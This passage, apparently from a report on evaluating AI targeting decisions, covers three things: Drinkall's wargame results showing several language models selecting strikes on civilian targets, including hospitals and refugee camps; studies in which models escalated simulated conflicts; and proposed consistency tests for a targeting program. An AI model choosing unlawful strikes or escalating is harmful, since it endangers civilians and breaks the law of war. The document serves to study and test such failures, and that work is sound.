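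| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either. The location of the crisis made little difference to civilian strikes.

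With six countries taking up to three actions a turn, a simulation could contain 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's attacks on civilian targets were a small share of the total. But those targets included hospitals and refugee camps, and deliberately attacking one is forbidden no matter how many other actions are lawful. This part of the test therefore has a right answer that doesn't depend on how lives and the mission are weighted.

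Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three historical attacks. The figures range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models selected rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

This measure is less informative about hard trade-offs. The simulation assigns no value to what a strike achieves, so the measure cannot show whether the harm was excessive. Because the measure is an average, it can also be higher for a model that causes fewer casualties in total. A model that bombs one railway station, causing 30 casualties, has a higher average than one that bombs ten bridges, causing 5 at each and 50 in total. The measure also leaves out strikes on military targets, so it would record no harm if a model destroyed the radar post and killed eight people next door.

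Drinkall acknowledges that the test may have encouraged aggression because half of the options were strikes, and that the casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. The test also had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether officers given the same list would have done better. The results may not apply to the much more capable models released since.

Other tests that Drinkall describes fill some of these gaps. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that some language models escalated simulated conflicts more readily than others. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame and found that they made different choices, including about how aggressively to act, but this difference does not show which group chose better. Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. This test is easy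 to grade because refusal is the right answer, but a model could refuse every unlawful order and still make bad choices among lawful plans.

### Testing a program at the radar post

A tester can learn a good deal about how a program chooses between A and B without knowing which is better. The tester changes one detail at a time and checks whether the program's recommendation changes as it should.

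- If the tester offers B and D, the program should never choose D.
- If B's expected civilian deaths rise from eight to nine, the program should not become more willing to recommend it.
- If the tester lists the plans in a different order or renames them, the recommendation should stay the same.
- If the tester offers A and A-plus, the version with better smoke cover, the program should prefer A-plus, even if it cannot rank either against B.

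De Wijze and colleagues ran similar checks on people. A program is easier to test this way because the tester can erase its memory of the last question and ask again hundreds of times.

These four checks test only whether a program is consistent, so a program that makes terrible trade-offs could still pass them all. One that treated a soldier's death as equal to twenty civilian deaths would pass. To detect such a program, the tester can keep raising the number of civilians B would kill until the program switches to A. If the program counts a soldier as one and a half civilians, it will switch once B's toll passes ten. If it counts a soldier as twenty, it will keep recommending the strike until the toll passes 121. Officers who disagree about whether the switch should come at seven or at ten can still agree that a program that switches only after 121 is unacceptable.

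The program should also be able to return the choice to the commander. But a program that returned every choice would be useless, even though it would never make a mistake in these tests. Testers should therefore include easy cases, such as a strike that would kill eight people to destroy a flag, and count how often the program fails to reject them by itself.
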